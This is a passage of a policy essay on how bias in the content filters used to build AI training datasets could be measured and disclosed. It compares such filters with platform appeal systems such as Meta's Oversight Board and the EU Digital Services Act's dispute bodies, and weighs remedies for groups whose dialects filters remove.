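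*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that more detail might not help much, because a list of what went into a dataset doesn't explain why the developer chose it, and without that explanation nobody can properly contest the choice. Developers make many of these decisions by trial and error, and later decisions depend on earlier ones. When they write the documentation afterwards, they present a tidy sequence of steps and leave out the options they rejected, so readers can't challenge decisions they don't know were made. Orr sees the current disclosures as what Douek calls transparency theater.

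Orr is right that reasons matter. The FineWeb team explained why it dropped one of C4's rules, so readers can disagree with that decision on its merits. OpenAI's reference to a "variety of techniques" doesn't give them enough information to do that.

However, giving reasons for a filter isn't enough, because a developer can honestly explain its purpose without knowing its effects. Google's word list rule for C4 was public and its purpose sounded reasonable, but the damage to writing in African American Language (AAL) became clear only when Dodge and colleagues measured it.

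### Figures that would reveal a biased filter

The worked example of a million documents shows why the choice of figures matters. Its classifier catches 90% of the 10,000 rule-breaking documents but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. In a variation on this example, 10,000 of the harmless documents are in a dialect that the classifier handles badly, and it wrongly flags 10% of those.

| | Dialect wrongly flagged at 2% | Dialect wrongly flagged at 10% |
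|---|---|---|
| All documents removed | 28,800 (2.88%) | 29,600 (2.96%) |
| Precision | 31.3% | 30.4% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Prevalence in the kept corpus | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Harmless dialect documents removed | 200 | 1,000 |

The dialect loses five times as many harmless documents, but the overall figures hardly change. Even if the filter wrongly flagged 46% of the dialect documents, as one of the classifiers tested by Sap and colleagues did with AAL tweets, it would remove only 3.32% of the corpus. A developer could publish every overall figure in this table, accurately and with an auditor's approval, without showing readers the bias.

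A useful report on a filter would therefore need at least four kinds of figures.

| Figure | How to measure it | Closest equivalent on platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Removals by category and language | Count what each step removes | Removal counts |
| Audited precision | Have people judge a random sample of removed documents | Meta's precision figure |
| Prevalence in the kept corpus | Have people judge a sample of kept documents | Prevalence, violative view rate |
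| Wrongful removals by group | Run the filter on harmless text from each group | Error rates by language under the DSA |

The share found automatically, which platforms publicised for years, does not belong on this list because filters are automatic, so the figure would always be 100%.

Removal counts are very easy to collect because the filtering software can record them as it runs. The Olmo 3 team already publishes document counts for each step. Developers should also measure how much text they remove, since some filters remove long pages more often than short ones. A high removal count for one language warrants investigation but doesn't prove bias, because that language may have more spam.

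Measuring precision requires people to read what the filter deleted. For the classifier in the example, a random sample of 1,000 removed documents would estimate its precision to within about 3 percentage points. The reviewers need a written rule, or they will disagree as much as the two students who judged sentences for Stranisci and colleagues. Some of them should know the dialects and languages in the sample. Someone other than the developer should draw the sample. For a filter on weapons research, vetted specialists could read the documents and publish only the result.

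Prevalence is harder to measure because the harmful documents that remain are so rare. At 0.1%, a sample of 4,000 kept documents would contain about four, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.26%. A sample of 100,000 would narrow that to between about 0.08% and 0.12%, but few developers would pay people to read that much. They could instead sample more heavily from documents that scored just below the threshold, where most of the misses are likely to be, and correct for the oversampling. They should also count a document once for each time the model trains on it, since these repeats are the closest equivalent to views on a platform.

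Of the figures on the list, only wrongful removals by group would directly reveal the problem in the example. A random sample of the corpus is a poor way to measure them. Among 4,000 documents, only about 40 would be harmless text in the dialect. The filter would flag about four of those if it was biased and perhaps one if it was not, and chance could easily produce that difference. Tested on 1,000 harmless documents known to be in the dialect, the filter would wrongly flag about 100 if it was biased and about 20 if it was not, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

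Developers would have to choose those documents carefully, because the dialect model that researchers have used on web corpora is too unreliable to select them. Interview transcripts and writing from people who describe their own dialect would be safer, although a filter may treat a transcript differently from a web page. An independent body could maintain a shared set of such texts for many groups and keep part of it secret, so developers couldn't tune their filters to pass. A lab could run this test without revealing any of its corpus.

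Quality filters need different treatment because they remove most of the documents they score, and there is no rule for judging whether a particular removal was a mistake. A developer could publish the share of documents the filter keeps for each language, dialect and subject, and explain any large differences.

These figures need to be published together. If a lab had to publish only precision, it could improve that figure by raising the filter's threshold. If it had to publish only prevalence, it could lower the threshold instead, as China's limits allow. Publishing both would reveal either choice, but not a bias against a small group.

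Labs could publish all these figures and still keep their thresholds and classifiers private. Judging 1,000 harmless documents in each of 20 languages would take only 20,000 decisions, and a lab could reuse those judgments whenever it changed its filter.

Orr's demand for reasons would apply to the results as well as the rules. If a lab found that its filter wrongly removed 10% of harmless text in one dialect and 2% elsewhere, it might have a defence, for instance that every alternative it tried let through far more abuse. It should publish that defence and list the alternatives next to the figures, so that speakers of the dialect can judge whether it tried hard enough.

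## Who can contest a filtering decision?

If a lab published figures showing that its filter removed too much of a dialect, the dialect's speakers would still have no way to get the filter changed. Facebook users can challenge a removal. In the EU, Meta must tell users why it removed their post and let them appeal, and they can then take the dispute to an outside body at Meta's expense.

### How appeals became a legal right

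Facebook began accepting appeals over individual posts in April 2018, a few weeks before the Santa Clara Principles called on every platform to offer them. Many companies offered appeals voluntarily. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) also mentions a German forerunner of the EU's current out-of-court dispute bodies, a self-regulatory scheme that ran from 2020 to 2023 under the country's law on illegal online content.

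The Digital Services Act (DSA) then required platforms across the EU to give users clear and specific reasons for removing content or restricting an account, according to the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*. Platforms must also handle complaints and tell users where else they can appeal.

The European Commission raised concerns about Meta's complaints process in October 2025. Meta offered to simplify how people report illegal content and challenge decisions on Facebook and Instagram. On 30 November 2026, the Commission announced that these commitments were now legally binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

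### The Oversight Board

Facebook announced the Oversight Board in 2018, when public trust in the company was very low, and the Board took its first cases in 2020. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, so the company can't take back money it has given, but it can decline to give more. In its annual report for 2024, the Oversight Board (2026) said that a $30 million contribution would fund it through 2027. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* describes that commitment as at least $30 million a year and reports a further $13 million in 2026.

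The Oversight Board's rulings on cases bind Meta. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* distinguishes in-depth decisions, rapid decisions for emergencies, and short decisions for cases where Meta changed its mind after the Board selected them. The Board's policy recommendations generally aren't binding, but Meta must respond to them within 60 days. MediaPost reports that Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations it received between 2020 and 2025.

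The Board hears very few cases. In 2022 it received about 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions. Its case numbers for 2026 have passed 40, and it decided some of those cases together. If the Board costs $30 million a year, each case costs roughly $700,000. That would be too much to spend on restoring one post, but the recommendations that come with a case can affect millions of other posts. In a review of its first five years, the Board acknowledged "frustrations" with its arm's-length role, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits ‘frustrations’ in oversight work* (2025).

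### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's routes handle far more cases. A user first complains to the platform, and can then choose among eleven certified dispute bodies, which are independent of the platforms and currently free for users. The figures below come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026); *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which tallies the largest platforms' own reports; and the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of the eleven bodies.

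| Route | Period | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to platforms | First two years of the Act | 165 million | 30% |
| Complaints to platforms | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| All outside bodies | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

The 85% probably reflects missing evidence more than bad moderation. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user by default. It did this in 72% of its decisions. Counting those defaults, platforms lost 88% of the centre's cases, close to the figure for all outside bodies. Missing evidence affected disputes over account suspensions most. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind but saw the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer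 than 150.

Winning a dispute may not help the user, because the outside bodies' decisions aren't binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures for User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where some of them work. TikTok's final treatment of the content matched the body's decision in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms.

Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system also has the wrong fees. In a laboratory experiment that influenced the DSA, platforms made more accurate decisions when users could appeal to an outside body. Users paid a substantial fee, which the platform refunded if they won, and the rulings were binding. The final law made the rulings non-binding and the fee small and optional. Users choose which body to use, so one that charges a fee loses business to those that don't. Hungary's body charged about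 €10 until its regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026.

Sullivan and colleagues write from experience with an industry group of platforms. Platforms pay for these disputes, so they have an obvious interest in fewer of them. Sullivan and colleagues' concern about weak cases has some support, since User Rights rejected 4,281 of its 8,749 cases as inadmissible. But about half of the rejected cases were outside the law's scope, and clearer instructions might prevent many of those without charging anyone.

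### Do individual appeals expose systematic errors?

Users took about one dispute to an outside body for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided in late 2025. Only a small share of removals lead to complaints. On YouTube in the spring of 2020, fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. People who appeal are also unusual, because they noticed the decision, knew how to appeal and thought it worth the trouble.

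For the same reason, a 39% reversal rate doesn't mean platforms get 39% of their decisions wrong. The rate also depends on how carefully a platform reconsiders. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions users complained about, and YouTube reversed 9.6%. YouTube's low rate could reflect good original decisions or grudging reviews. YouTube also reported 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which may discourage some people from appealing.

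The most serious criticism, which follows from Evelyn Douek's, is that a ruling on one post shows little about the rule or threshold behind it. A reviewer who restores a post in a Palestinian dialect can't tell from that post whether the software routinely makes the same mistake on posts in that dialect.

Supporters reply that rulings accumulate into a record of platforms' errors. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, sees "enormous potential" in the outside bodies. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, disagreed with platforms in 70% of 1,433 cases where they had left up posts reported as hate speech, including attacks on Roma people and migrants. Eder and colleagues suggest platforms could use well-reasoned rulings to adjust thresholds and retrain moderators. Default decisions add almost nothing to this record, because nobody outside the platform has seen the content.

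The supporters' strongest example is the review of Meta's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, which began with Palestinians' complaints about individual removals. The complaints showed what to investigate, but comparing moderation in the two languages required access to Meta's data.

The Commission is now examining how well these procedures work. A study it ordered found in November 2026 that the system of outside bodies was operating, but that its effectiveness depended on better cooperation (European Commission, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*). Problem areas included fees, the implementation of decisions and the exchange of information about cases. In December the Commission asked the public for evidence on both complaints and outside disputes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

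### Rights to leave a corpus

The owner of a web page has none of these routes when a filter drops the page from training data. The owner gets no notice or reason and so has nothing to appeal, though sending notices would make little sense when most dropped documents are copies or junk.

The DSA doesn't fill the gap, because its duty to give reasons protects people who post on a service, not site owners whose pages a crawler collected. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT to the Act's list of very large search engines in August 2026. The listing may increase scrutiny of what ChatGPT shows its users, but it gives site owners no say over what OpenAI filtered out of its training data.

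Existing rights mostly help people keep material out of training data. Site owners can use robots.txt to turn crawlers away. Privacy law in the EU and elsewhere lets people object to a lab's use of their personal data, or ask the lab to correct or delete it. Where European law applies, Anthropic promises to answer such requests within a month, or up to three months for complex ones, but it warns that these rights are limited and that acting on requests about training data is complex. Someone whose memoir a filter dropped could ask which personal data Anthropic holds about them, but they have no right to ask why the memoir is missing or to have it put back.

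BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, made it unusually easy for programmers to have their code removed from training data. In 2022 it released The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code from GitHub, and a web tool called "Am I in The Stack?". Programmers can enter their GitHub username to see which of their projects are in the collection, and can ask BigCode to leave them out of future versions. Before training its StarCoder2 models, BigCode removed 1,561 projects belonging to 91 users and organisations, though removing a project doesn't change models already trained on it.

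The same sort of lookup could help people who want their work included, since a programmer can see that a project is missing. But the tool doesn't show whether the project was left out because it was a duplicate, had the wrong licence or failed a filter.

A general right to be included in training data would probably attract the wrong people. Few memoirists would spend an afternoon getting one page included, but companies that sell search rankings would submit millions of adverts, and the developer would then need another filter to screen the appeals.

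### Who is harmed when a filter is wrong?

When a filter wrongly drops a page from the training data, the page stays online, so its author usually loses nothing. The harm may fall on someone who later asks a chatbot for help in African American Language (AAL) and gets a worse answer because the model learned from too little AAL text. That person may never have written a web page, and can't tell from a bad answer whether a filter caused it.

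The harm therefore falls on a group, and individual appeals would do little to repair it. The word list removed about 166,000 AAL pages from C4, by a dialect model's rough count. If the pages' owners had appealed 3% of the removals and won half of those appeals, roughly the rates on YouTube in 2020, Google would have restored about 2,500 pages, or 1.5% of the loss. Dropping the word list would have restored all 166,000, including pages whose owners had never heard of C4.

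But not every group wants more of its language in these corpora. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has kept control of its Māori-language recordings so that outside companies can't profit from them without the community's consent. A developer who wants to correct an imbalance still has to ask the people concerned.

### Remedies for a group

Publishing a filter lets outsiders look for this kind of harm without waiting for anyone to complain, as Dodge and colleagues did with C4. But some later dataset builders kept C4's word list, so publication alone doesn't guarantee a correction. The work also falls on academics, who usually do it after the model is finished.

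A lab that won't publish its filter could still let people test it. Jigsaw did this with Perspective, which is how Sap and colleagues found its bias against African American Language (AAL). A lab could offer a similar service to approved researchers and limit the number of queries, so that spammers couldn't use it to learn how to get their pages past the filter. Running the service would cost little compared with training a model. Researchers would learn how the filter treats the texts they submit, but not how much similar text it has already removed.

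Measuring that requires an audit of the removed pages, so the developer would have to keep a random sample of what the filter deleted. Auditors who never receive the text would be in the same position as Appeals Centre Europe when a platform doesn't send it the disputed content. If three people each spent three minutes on every page in a sample of 1,000, the reading would take 150 hours, a trivial expense for a leading lab.

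BigScience brought in speakers of the languages in its ROOTS corpus before filtering it. They helped set thresholds for the web-crawled part, about 38% of the total, and adapt word lists meant to catch pornography so that the filter would not treat every mention of sex as pornographic. This gave them a say while the decision was still easy to change. Measuring how many mistakes they prevented would require an audit of the dropped pages.

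Consultation takes a great deal of people's time. BigScience relied on a large group of volunteers for 46 languages, while the Apertus corpus covers 1,811. The few fluent speakers consulted may also know little about dialects other than their own.

An outside body with access to the filters and the removed text could take complaints from groups instead of page owners. A language association could report that several models handle its language badly, and the body could check whether their filters were the cause. Appeals Centre Europe already accepts disputes from organisations. The European Commission can inspect AI models, but its published requirements for training data don't cover how filters treat different groups.

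Such a body would need legal powers to obtain evidence and make labs respond, since dispute bodies without those powers depend on the platforms' goodwill. It wouldn't need the Oversight Board's budget if it ran the same tests on every lab's filter instead of debating individual pages. Its rulings would usually come too late to affect the model that prompted the complaint, but they could change the filter for the next one.
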